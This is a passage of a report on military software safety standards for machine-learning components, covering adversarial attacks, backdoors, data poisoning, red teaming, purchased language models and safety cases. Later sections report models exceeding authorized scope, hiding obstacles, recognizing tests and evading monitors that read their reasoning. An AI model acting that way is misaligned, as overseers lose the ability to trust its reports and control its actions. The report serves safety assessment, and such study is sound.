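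A low failure rate against a fixed set of attacks therefore does not justify assigning a probability level. A better safeguard is to restrict what the model can do. For example, ordinary code could reject any route not on an approved list, so a successful attack could only swap one approved route for another.

Models that only advise people are also targets. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) describes corrupting data as a possible military strategy against AI that supports decisions. Security staff can use the 2025 edition of a list of attacks and defenses from NIST, the US standards institute, to describe such threats consistently in the hazard record. SAFE-AI, a framework from the research organization MITRE, helps them choose security controls for those threats.

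### Why random testing gives no bound

A trial of 60,000 random encounters without a miss supports a claim about the average miss rate, Σ e(x) P(x), which counts each error e(x) in proportion to how often its input occurs in service, P(x). An attacker replaces P(x) with a choice of inputs, A(x):

attacker's success rate = Σ e(x) A(x)

If the attacker can find and produce even one input that the network gets wrong, A(x) can put all its weight on that input, and the attack succeeds 100 percent of the time, however small the average is.

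Suppose the inputs that fool the truck's network turn up by chance in one encounter in a billion. A trial of 60,000 encounters would have a 0.006 percent chance of including one. Testers would need 3 billion encounters, or about 5,700 years at one a minute, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. An enemy who knows the network, however, can search for such inputs directly. Backdoors cause the same difficulty, because a random trial is unlikely to contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

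### What certified robustness covers

Certified robustness replaces sampling with a guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter the network's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image and let the network vote. If the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

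R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a distance on the normal curve. With σ at 0.25 and p at 98 percent, R is about 0.5. On ImageNet, a standard image test set, the method gave correct, certified answers at that size for 49 percent of images.

A change of 0.5, the certified limit, is tiny. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a change of size 0.5 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image, each value shifts by a third of one brightness level. A printed patch that fills 50 by 50 pixels and shifts each value by 0.3 makes a change of size 26, about 50 times the limit.

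Other certificates cover patches. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) certified 62.1 percent of ImageNet images against one square patch covering 2 percent of the picture. The 50 by 50 patch covers 5 percent. An enemy can use a larger patch than the engineers chose, and a certificate doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a change larger than the certificate covers. The truck's team can use certificates to compare two networks, but shouldn't lower the probability level because of them.

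### What adversarial testing finds

In adversarial testing, a "red team" plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. It can find weaknesses that random trials would miss, and each success gives the program a specific case to fix. If the red team finds nothing, that shows only that this team couldn't make the system fail with the time and access it had. The test report should therefore state how long the team worked and whether it had the model's parameter file.

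The military is still developing this capability. In 2025 the manager of SABER told DARPA that there was no well-developed way to assess fielded AI systems for such weaknesses. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a program of about two years. After four months of planning, red teams spend nine months on uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeat the exercises with drones. The manager mentions resupply as one use of such vehicles, so the work is similar to the truck example. He also argues that people have focused too much on the model, when an enemy could instead target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

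In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. The program's public descriptions include no success rates that the truck's team could use. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that security staff are paying more attention to weapons generally. This may make it easier for a safety lead to find a partner for the shared record.

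### What independent sensors leave open

The scanner is the truck's best protection because it limits the harm even if nobody predicted the attack. A printed pattern that fools the network doesn't change the distance the scanner measures to the person wearing it. The scanner works equally well against a poisoned network if the scanner has its own circuit to the brakes.

But the scanner's 1 in 100 failure rate comes from ordinary conditions, and an enemy can look for conditions in which it fails. An enemy able to defeat both sensors is a common cause of failure, so the two no longer count as independent safeguards. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team must consider effects on several sensors, not just one, such as the cameras and laser scanner on a ground vehicle. The truck's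 program should likewise test its sensors together.

### A sample hazard entry

The standard already requires the hazard tracking system to include the hazard, the mishap, the risk assessments, the mitigations, their verification and any risk acceptance. The entry below adds the threat and lists an owner for each half. Its figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck is moving with a person in its path and does not brake |
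| Mishap | The truck strikes and kills the person |
| Causal factor | An enemy makes the network miss the person, through an altered input or poisoned training data |
| Severity and criticality | Catastrophic; SwCI 1 |
| Threat assumption (security lead) | The enemy has the parameter file and can reach the route. Plan for five attacked encounters in a truck's wartime life. Review when intelligence changes |
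| Consequence (safety lead) | The network fails in every attacked encounter, so only the backups count |
| Initial risk, no backup | Level A, High |
| Current risk, scanner at full speed | 5 × 0.01, or about 0.05: level B, High |
| Target risk | Below 0.001: level D, Serious. The scanner and bumper may both fail in fewer than 2 of 10,000 attacked encounters |
| Selected mitigations | Walking pace in threatened areas; separate power and brake circuits for the scanner and bumper; checksum on the parameter file; controlled access to training data |
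| Measures that earn no credit in the probability | Certified robustness; a red-team test that found nothing |
| Verification | About 15,000 staged encounters at walking pace, with dummies and the network switched off, in which the scanner or bumper always stops the truck in time; red-team test of all sensors together |
| Risk during the red-team test | Only dummies in the truck's path; range closed to people |
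| What would reopen the entry | Evidence that an enemy can defeat the scanner; a retrained network; a new source of training data |
| Linked security item | Number of the matching item in the Plan of Action and Milestones |
| Status | Open; no official has accepted the risk |

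## Using a commercial pretrained model

The supply truck's program could buy its person detector instead of training one. A pretrained model is a network that a vendor has already trained, usually on a large general collection of images or text. Buying one saves the cost of training, but the program gets less evidence for its hazard log.

### How the standard treats purchased software

Under MIL-STD-882E, a purchased model is a non-developmental item (NDI), something a program uses but does not develop. NDIs include commercial products, software from other programs, and equipment that the government gives a contractor. The Department of Defense includes all of these in its definition of software. A purchased detector therefore gets the same criticality index as one the program trained itself. For the truck, that index is SwCI 1.

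The buyer often can't do the analysis that SwCI 1 requires. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) explains that vendors commonly release compiled programs with limited documentation. Engineers should still analyze the product from the outside as thoroughly as they can. If SwCI 1 tasks are left incomplete, the risk is High no matter who wrote the software.

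When the government supplies the model, the contractor may argue that the model's safety is the government's responsibility, so the contract has to specify who is responsible. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities warn that a safety program will probably fall short if the statement of work doesn't define the developer's safety tasks and deliverables.

The handbook includes an example score for comparing commercial products. Evaluators rate their confidence in the product, its influence on safety, and its complexity, which is the average of separate ratings for safety, testability and integration. The "measure of success" is:

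(confidence × influence × complexity / 125) × 100

The divisor implies that each rating goes up to 5. A product rated 4 on everything would score only 51 percent, so the score is not the probability that the product will work. It may help a team compare two detectors, but it doesn't belong in a risk assessment.

### What the buyer may not get

Without the training data, the truck's team can't count the photographs of people in snow or look for poisoned examples. It also can't tell whether the vendor trained the model on the public test set that the vendor uses to advertise the model's accuracy.

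Development records would show how many networks the vendor trained and how it chose among them. If the vendor trained 20 and picked the one with the highest test score, that score probably overstates the network's performance.

The vendor's specification, if there is one, describes a product for a general market, so it won't include a requirement such as detecting a crouching soldier at 30 meters. The program has to write that requirement itself, and it can hold the vendor to it only if the contract includes it.

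The buyer may not get a fixed version of the model. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could change the parameters, built-in instructions or filters without the buyer knowing. A buyer that holds the parameter file can freeze it and check at each startup that it hasn't changed.

### How well the usual remedies work

Appendix B of the standard suggests input and output testing for non-developmental software, and partitioning as a design measure. The handbook adds wrappers, layers of ordinary code that check a product's inputs and outputs. The Department of Defense warns that simply trusting a commercial product "virtually guarantees that a hazard will occur" at some point in the system's life.

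| Remedy | Pretrained person detector | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output testing | Needs no source code, but still takes 60,000 staged encounters to support level D | Harder, because nobody can list the likely inputs and someone must judge each answer |
| Wrapper | Catches late or malformed outputs, but not a normal-looking low score for a person | Works if the model must choose from an approved list, but can't tell whether a paragraph is true |
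| Partitioning | Stops a crash from spreading to the brake code, but can't separate functions inside the network | Keeps the model away from commands and files it doesn't need |
| Removing unneeded functions | Ordinary code can ignore object types that the truck doesn't use | Engineers can block some outputs, but can't unload an ability like a program module |
| Service history | Relevant for the same version in similar scenes, if someone recorded the misses | Weaker, because customers give the model different tasks and instructions |

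Unneeded functions can be dangerous. The handbook describes a Navy program that kept an operating system's file editor so that maintenance staff could install software updates. Sailors discovered the editor and used it to fix problems, and one of their fixes overrode a safety interlock, which could have led to an accidental weapon launch. Engineers can sometimes remove an editor, but a language model's ability to write code is spread through its parameters, so a program using the model has to restrict what it can access and what happens to its output instead.

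Service history is weak evidence even for a detector. The handbook treats it as a source of "clues" about a product's safety and reliability. Suppose customers with similar vehicles have had 100,000 encounters with people and reported no misses. If they would have reported every miss, the record supports a miss rate below 3 in 100,000, which is within the truck's limit. But if they would have noticed and reported only one miss in 20, it supports only a rate below 6 in 10,000, 12 times the limit.

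### Fine-tuning and responsibility

The truck's team would probably fine-tune a purchased detector by training it further on the team's own photographs. Under the handbook, a modified commercial product counts as developed software and must meet all the requirements for such software. A product modified by its vendor stays commercial only if the vendor offers the new version to all its customers. A detector that a vendor retrained for this truck alone would be a newly designed component.

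A contractor might argue that it changed only a small part of the model. One common method leaves a layer's original parameters W alone, trains two smaller tables of numbers, B and A, and adds their product to W:

h = φ((W + BA)x + b)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million parameters. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the team trains only 16,000 new ones. But the product BA also has a million values, so it can change the effect of every original parameter. The number of new parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behavior has changed.

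Written instructions to a language model are a less clear case because they leave the parameters unchanged. The standard counts computer data as software, so the safest interpretation is that the instructions are software the program developed, even though it bought the model. The program should put the instructions under configuration control and repeat the tests when anyone edits them.

A program that fine-tunes a commercial pretrained model takes on a developer's duties but doesn't have the vendor's development records. It can check its own photographs and labels, analyze the new component's hazards, and repeat the full set of tests. It can't check the vendor's training data, so it should record that gap in the hazard tracking system.

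### Claude in the Maven Smart System

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the US military's use of a commercial language model in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

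Much less is public about testing. Kane and Chaudhry question whether the department can evaluate such systems before deploying them, but they give no error rate for Claude on this task. There also appears to be no public evidence that anyone applied MIL-STD-882E to Maven, though a reviewer could still anticipate the arguments over Maven's control category.

A strike on friendly troops whom the system mistook for the enemy would be a mishap of Catastrophic severity. A strike on the intended military target is not a mishap, because the harm is intentional. The amended standard also requires programs to consider civilian harm.

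Category 4 excludes information that could lead to unintended deaths, though a contractor could argue for it because Claude supplied information and people made the decisions. Category 3 would require several independent safeguards. Analysts who confirmed each target from separate intelligence might count as one, and an automatic check against a list of protected sites as another. With category 3, the index would be SwCI 2. If the analysts read only Claude's summary, they wouldn't be an independent check, and a cautious reviewer would insist on SwCI 1.

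A program that claimed category 3 would also have to show that it had enough reviewers to keep pace. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes half an hour, a day's list requires 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

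### Test results apply to one version

A buyer without the vendor's records depends on black-box testing, in which testers see only inputs and outputs. The results can differ greatly between models and between versions of the same model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

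| Model | Vendor | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answered 60 percent of questions correctly and had a rate of 59 percent would give wrong answers to about 24 percent of all questions. At a rate of 4 percent, it would give wrong answers to fewer than 2 percent. A low rate doesn't necessarily make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rates also don't apply to targeting or route planning, so a program has to measure errors on its own task.

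The rate of guessing in Google's models almost tripled between Argon and Carbon. According to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), Google released Carbon only two weeks after opening Argon to paying users. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon was substantially better at coding and knowledge work. A program that checked only overall scores could have accepted the upgrade without noticing the extra guessing.

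GPT-6.2 Sol had a similar problem. It gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index but lost 14 on one coding test because it omitted key facts more often than its predecessor.

Behavior can also improve sharply from one model to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A hazard analysis based on either result would be wrong for the other model.

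Programs would save work if they could ignore changes that don't affect safety. The handbook describes how Lockheed Martin safety staff tried to list the characteristics of a commercial product that could affect safety, so they would know which updates to examine. This proved difficult, partly because a change can affect safety indirectly. It would be even harder for a neural network, since retraining can alter every parameter.

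If a supplier won't announce changes, the handbook suggests comparing files. A program can't do that with a model on the vendor's servers, but it can send the same 300 inputs every day and check whether any answers change. This test would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a change that affects 1 percent of answers, but only a 3 percent chance of detecting one that affects 1 in 10,000.

### Models that recognize tests

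Black-box testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in service. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gives a reason to doubt this. As quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), it reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

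Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2 percent of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90 percent of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. A result of 0 percent could therefore mean that a model behaves better, that it recognizes more tests, or both.

The program can reduce this problem by running the model on real work without showing its answers to operators, and later comparing those answers with the correct ones. This removes many of the clues that a situation is artificial. But someone still has to establish the correct answers, which can be slow or impossible for military targets.

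### What vendors can supply and what policy requires

A system card, which is a vendor's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, can suggest failure modes for the hazard log. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. If the truck's program used such a model to plan routes, it should test whether the model mentions when a depot report is missing. The system card can't supply a failure rate for route planning unless the vendor tested that task under similar conditions.

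Vendors can also let a program test the exact version it will use. Freezing that version is simple if the vendor delivers the parameter file. Otherwise, the vendor has to keep an old model running on its servers, and the buyer will probably have to pay for that. Advance notice of changes should cost much less.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release but leaves the method to future guidance. A Barrier Removal Board can waive testing and contracting requirements that are not in statute. MIL-STD-882E is a department standard, so a waiver could presumably cover it.

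A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum assigned neither an office nor funding to the work. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the department had expanded the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Replacing one vendor's model with another's creates a new component, even if the screens and instructions stay the same.

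The truck's trial of 60,000 encounters would take 1,000 hours with one truck, which is longer than the 720 hours in 30 days. The 30-day rule concerns frontier models, so it probably wouldn't apply to a small person detector. If it did apply to part of the truck, the program could try the new model first in work with no safety impact and keep the old version in safety-significant functions until testing was complete. The program should get written confirmation that the rule allows this.

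More specific Army rules may follow, since Mutuel lists non-developmental items and data sets among the subjects of the Aviation and Missile Command's revised software safety regulation. Until such rules exist, the contract is a program's best protection.

### Contract items and uses to exclude

| Contract item | What the vendor should agree to | What to exclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version freeze | Keep the parameters, built-in instructions, filters and settings unchanged until the program agrees to a change | Any safety-significant function |
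| Change notice | Give notice long enough for full retesting and renewed approval, and describe the changes | Any safety-significant function that depends on the vendor's servers |
| Evaluation access | Allow enough tests of the exact version and settings that the program will use | Any function that needs a measured failure rate |
| Test records | Supply the numbers of trials and failures, the settings, and any signs that the model recognized a test | Credit for the vendor's test results |
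| Training data statement | List sources, dates, known gaps and any public test sets in the data | Credit for public test scores |
| Failure reports | Pass on failures that other customers report, with versions and conditions | Credit for service history |
| Fine-tuning terms | State who trains, who retests and who keeps each parameter file | A modified model in any safety-significant function |
| Continued use | Let the program keep running the frozen version if the vendor withdraws it | Functions that the mission cannot suspend |

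Even with all of these items, a language model should not command hazardous equipment unless a separate, verified safeguard can prevent the harm. It should also not be the only check on whether a target is civilian. If the vendor won't agree to a version freeze or evaluation access, the program should limit the model to category 5 work, such as drafting reports that nobody uses for safety decisions.

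A purchased person detector could still be suitable for the truck. The program would need to hold the parameter file, test the detector in its own staged encounters, and keep the laser scanner as an independent backup.

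## Presenting the evidence: completed tasks or a reasoned argument

Whether a program trains its person detector or buys one, a reviewer outside the team has to judge the evidence that the detector is safe. The developer can show that the team completed every task a standard prescribes, or state a claim about safety and use the evidence to argue for it.

For software, MIL-STD-882 relies mostly on prescribed tasks. It also requires a log of every hazard, and a contract can require Task 301, a safety assessment report that summarizes the hazards and remaining risks. These records contain most of the material for an argument, but the standard doesn't prescribe a way to connect them to the conclusion that the truck is safe enough.

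### The parts of a safety argument

Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to industrial disasters, from the Windscale reactor fire in 1957 to the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988. The main parts are:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the network misses fewer than 5 people in 100,000".
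- The context fixes what the claim covers, such as the software version, routes and weather.
- A strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one.
- Evidence is the test result, analysis or record that supports a claim.
- Counter-evidence is anything that suggests a claim is false or poorly supported.

Counter-evidence can rebut an argument or undercut it. A report that the network missed a soldier in a poncho would be a rebuttal, because it supports the opposite conclusion. The discovery that testers had photographed only five soldiers would undercut the argument by weakening the reason to believe that the network doesn't miss people, though it wouldn't show that the network does miss them.

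Hawkins also recommends keeping the reasons the system is safe apart from the reasons to trust the evidence. For the truck, the scanner's separate brake circuit belongs in the main argument, and the testers' qualifications belong in a supporting one. If a team mixes the two, the reader may have to search a long document to find out what prevents a collision.

### A short argument for the person detector

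| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The truck has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a person in its path during its life |
| Context | One frozen parameter file; listed routes and weather; speeds up to 8 meters per second; 2,000 encounters in the truck's life |
| Strategy | Show that the network rarely misses anyone, and that the scanner nearly always stops the truck when it does |
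| Network claim | It misses fewer than 5 people in 100,000. Evidence: 74,000 independent encounters without a miss, spread over the listed conditions |
| Scanner claim | It fails for fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the network misses. Evidence: 368 encounters in conditions that defeat the network, without a failure |
| Version claim | Every truck runs the version that the team tested. Evidence: a checksum at each startup |
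| Counter-evidence | Testers used dummies in most of the encounters |

The counter-evidence undercuts the network claim because the network may detect dummies more reliably than people. Suppose the team responds by filming 2,000 volunteers from behind a barrier and comparing each with a dummy in the same pose and place, and the network detects both every time. As with 2,000 matching simulator tests, this result can't support a limit below about 1.5 misses in 1,000 encounters, which is 30 times the permitted rate. In the worst case, the chance of a fatal collision would be about 3 in 100, putting it at probability level B instead of level D.

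The team therefore can't yet make its main claim. It could compare far more pairs, or look for evidence that dummies are harder for the network to detect than people, which would make the trial stricter than real use.

### The checklist for the same detector

A checklist for the truck might have five tasks: requirements analysis, architecture analysis, design analysis, code analysis (with approved substitutes for the network) and in-depth safety testing. The team could truthfully mark all five complete without mentioning the dummies. But a checklist makes some omissions easier to see than an argument does, because the developer doesn't choose the tasks on it.

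| Fact about the program | In the checklist | In the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Testers mostly used dummies | Hidden by "testing complete" | Visible if someone looked for counter-evidence |
| Tests ran all the code that operates the network | A completed task | Little weight, since it supports no claim about recognizing people |
| Nobody tested a damaged camera cable | An unfinished task, if the list includes that test | Easy to miss, since no claim mentions the cable |
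| Another contractor offers a rival detector | Reviewers can compare the same tasks line by line | Reviewers must first understand two different arguments |

### AMLAS, the University of York's method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give developers a process for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages, each of which ends with the team filling in a template argument:

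1. The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, taking account of backups such as the scanner.
2. It translates these into requirements that it can test on a model.
3. It specifies, collects and validates the data.
4. It trains the model and tests it during development.
5. It verifies the finished model against the requirements.
6. It installs the model in the system and tests the two together.

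The translation in stage 2 is the least familiar to a safety engineer. In the guidance's example, a self-driving car 50 meters from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A tester can check that rule on any labeled image, but the team still has to explain why 10 percent is tight enough to prevent a collision. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* provides this kind of justification for its aircraft example by deriving a limit on misses per image from a tolerable failure rate for the system.

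AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labeled examples before deployment, so it suits the truck's frozen network better than it suits a language model. It also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If nobody had thought of the soldier who bends down in front of the bumper, the truck could still have killed that soldier, even with a flawless AMLAS argument. York later published SACE, an eight-stage process for the whole system, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes as sitting above AMLAS.

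Early users of AMLAS include NHS Digital and the British Standards Institution, according to Silicon Republic. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator, published a complete AMLAS safety case in 2022 for a deliberately simple set of conditions. These uses are good evidence that a team can carry out the process, but they don't show that it makes the components safer.

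### British defence rules

As Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the January 2005 issue of the British Defence Standard 00-56 stopped mandating specific processes. It instead required defence contractors to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence.

Issue 8 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) still lets contractors choose their methods of analysis if they justify the choice in the safety case. It also deals directly with learned components. If a contractor can't trace a safety requirement into the software, it must provide an alternative argument that keeps the hazard log valid. Under MIL-STD-882E, being unable to trace the requirement can leave a SwCI 1 task incomplete.

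If Britain bought the supply truck, the contractor could offer the evidence it had produced under MIL-STD-882. The contractor would have to show that the US standard's safety management requirements were equivalent to the British ones, and add safety requirements to cover any shortfall.

The Ministry of Defence's further policy for AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, states that prescribing how to resolve the differences between AI and ordinary software is "neither possible nor appropriate". It calls the resulting uncertainty "assurance risk" and forbids the use of AI where that risk is too great. Where a program can tolerate the risk, suppliers of safety-related models must show that they have suitable people, processes and experience, as well as evidence for the safety argument. The cover note says the policy is partly an ideal because many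 of the supporting tools are still in development.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists AMLAS as guidance for British military aircraft. To supplement the safety argument, it recommends models that stay fixed in service and safety monitors developed with traditional techniques. Where a program can't comply because no suitable AI standard exists, the authority expects it to keep monitoring the system for counter-evidence. The Ministry of Defence still uses safety case reports, and its *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) ties them, where they apply, to a project's approval points.

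### The 2025 framework for US defense AI

Kapusta and colleagues propose something similar for the US Department of Defense. The main claim for every AI system would be that it will achieve its intended results within a defined scope, throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. A truck that never hit anyone but seldom delivered its supplies would not meet this claim, although it might satisfy a safety case.

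The work has three phases. The program first defines its claims, decides what evidence they need, and writes an assurance plan. It then tests and improves the system until the people responsible accept the argument. After the system is fielded, the program monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes, such as retraining.

The framework doesn't replace MIL-STD-882. A program can reuse its MIL-STD-882 hazard analyses and test reports as evidence, which should avoid some duplicate work. But the framework doesn't set a tolerable risk, choose methods of analysis or assign roles, so two programs could follow it and demand very different evidence. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework. They acknowledge that practical use will require more detail and leave templates and examples to future work.

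### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In the speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) attributed the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A skeptical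 reviewer could have undercut that reasoning by asking whether leaking fuel had simply not reached the hot pipe yet.

Both sides of the debate can cite this case. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, which implies that the method could have worked. Critics can reply that a method is a weak safeguard if it fails whenever its users already believe the system is safe. The team did most of the work on the safety case before the January 2005 standard called for explicit arguments, so the Nimrod is an imperfect test of that approach.

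### The case against arguments

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is among the best-known critiques of safety cases. In Hawkins's summary, Leveson argues that a developer who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. Developers may also treat the safety case as paperwork, or write it after the design is finished, when they can no longer change much. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

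The critics and defenders disagree about whether prescribed tasks avoid this bias. In a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that they do, because a developer who must follow a set process doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. Ladkin (2014) replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft equipment don't suffer from the same bias. According to a message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of rules.

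Leveson's argument is convincing about the choice of tasks but less convincing about how people carry them out. A team that expects the truck to pass can still schedule most of its encounters for summer, or find a reason to exclude a trial in which the network missed someone.

Hawkins's remedy is to pause after each level of the argument and search for challenges before developing the next, with independent reviews along the way. The worked example, an insulin pump with three hazards, makes the method clear but doesn't test whether the method reduces bias. British regulators have tried to teach the same lesson. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

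There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede this in *Safety Cases*, even though all three work at the University of York, which developed AMLAS. They found little serious research on whether the effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work.

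They reply that hardly anyone has tested the alternatives either, because serious accidents are rare and no company will develop the same system twice for an experiment. They suggest a study, which nobody has yet run, comparing safety cases with hazard logs and with the records that aviation software standards require, over five years of operation. One of their hypotheses is that a clearer argument would make little difference for ordinary aircraft braking software but would reduce accidents and other safety problems with software that taxis an aircraft by itself. If they are right, arguments are most useful for new kinds of components, such as the truck's network.

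Assigning numbers to an argument doesn't solve the problem. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any technique for calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results. Proponents usually support their technique with an example that produces a plausible answer, not with an experiment. The truck's team can calculate limits from its trial results, but it should be wary of including a guess such as "90 percent sure that the labels are accurate" in the same calculation.

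### The case against prescribed tasks

A team can complete tasks designed for code without learning anything about its network. For example, tests can achieve full code coverage on an untrained network. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* raises the more general concern that a standard usually omits the reasons its drafters presumably had for believing that their tasks would make software safe. Reviewers only check that the evidence satisfies the standard, so they may not notice when a new kind of component breaks one of the drafters' assumptions.

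Supporters of prescription can answer that the solution is to write better tasks, as the Navy has attempted with its level-of-rigor tasks for AI. Prescribed tasks also prevent a persuasive contractor from arguing its way out of difficult work, which is a good reason to keep a list. But somebody still has to explain why finishing the new tasks would make a learned component safe.

Another option is to borrow tasks from a more detailed standard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* proposes using the car industry's safety measures and analyses for military electrical and electronic systems. The paper calls MIL-STD-882 the "less prescriptive" standard because of how it handles mitigations for each level of risk, which doesn't conflict with the software tasks in section 4.4.

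The paper finds no direct match between the two standards' risk levels. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well they can control it. The supply truck has no driver aboard, so its team would first have to decide whose control to rate. The borrowed tasks could improve the camera wiring and the brake controller, but they are less useful for the network. At its most demanding level, ISO 26262 also recommends modified condition/decision coverage.

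### What a hybrid would require

The truck's program could keep the prescribed tasks and add an argument that explains what each result contributes. This would require several things that MIL-STD-882E doesn't supply:

- The team links every task to a claim. Code coverage would then count only toward claims about the ordinary code.
- The contractor drafts the argument before collecting images. At that stage, the problem with the dummies would change the test plan. After the trial, it could invalidate 74,000 encounters.
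- Someone outside the development team looks for counter-evidence. Under the British standard, the ministry appoints any independent safety auditor, and the contractor must give that person reasonable access to its safety information. A US program office could write similar terms into its contract.
- The argument states in advance what would overturn each claim. For example, a network at the permitted limit of 5 misses in 100,000 would miss three or more people in 10,000 encounters only 1.4 percent of the time. Three misses in that many encounters across the fleet should therefore reopen the argument.
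- The contract describes the argument as a deliverable. The program office could call out Task 301 and specify that the safety assessment report must include the claims, evidence and counter-evidence.

A good argument alone can't close an unfinished SwCI 1 task, so the High risk stays on record unless both sides have approved a substitute.

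## Accepting the risk and keeping the acceptance valid after fielding

An official has to sign for the truck's remaining risk, however good the safety argument is. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The standard sets no upper limit on that risk, so a program may field a system at High risk if the proper authority signs.

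### Who signs

In DoDI 5000.88, the Department of Defense assigns the signatures as follows:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Formal concurrence by the user representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, or the defense acquisition executive | Required |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Required |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | Not required |

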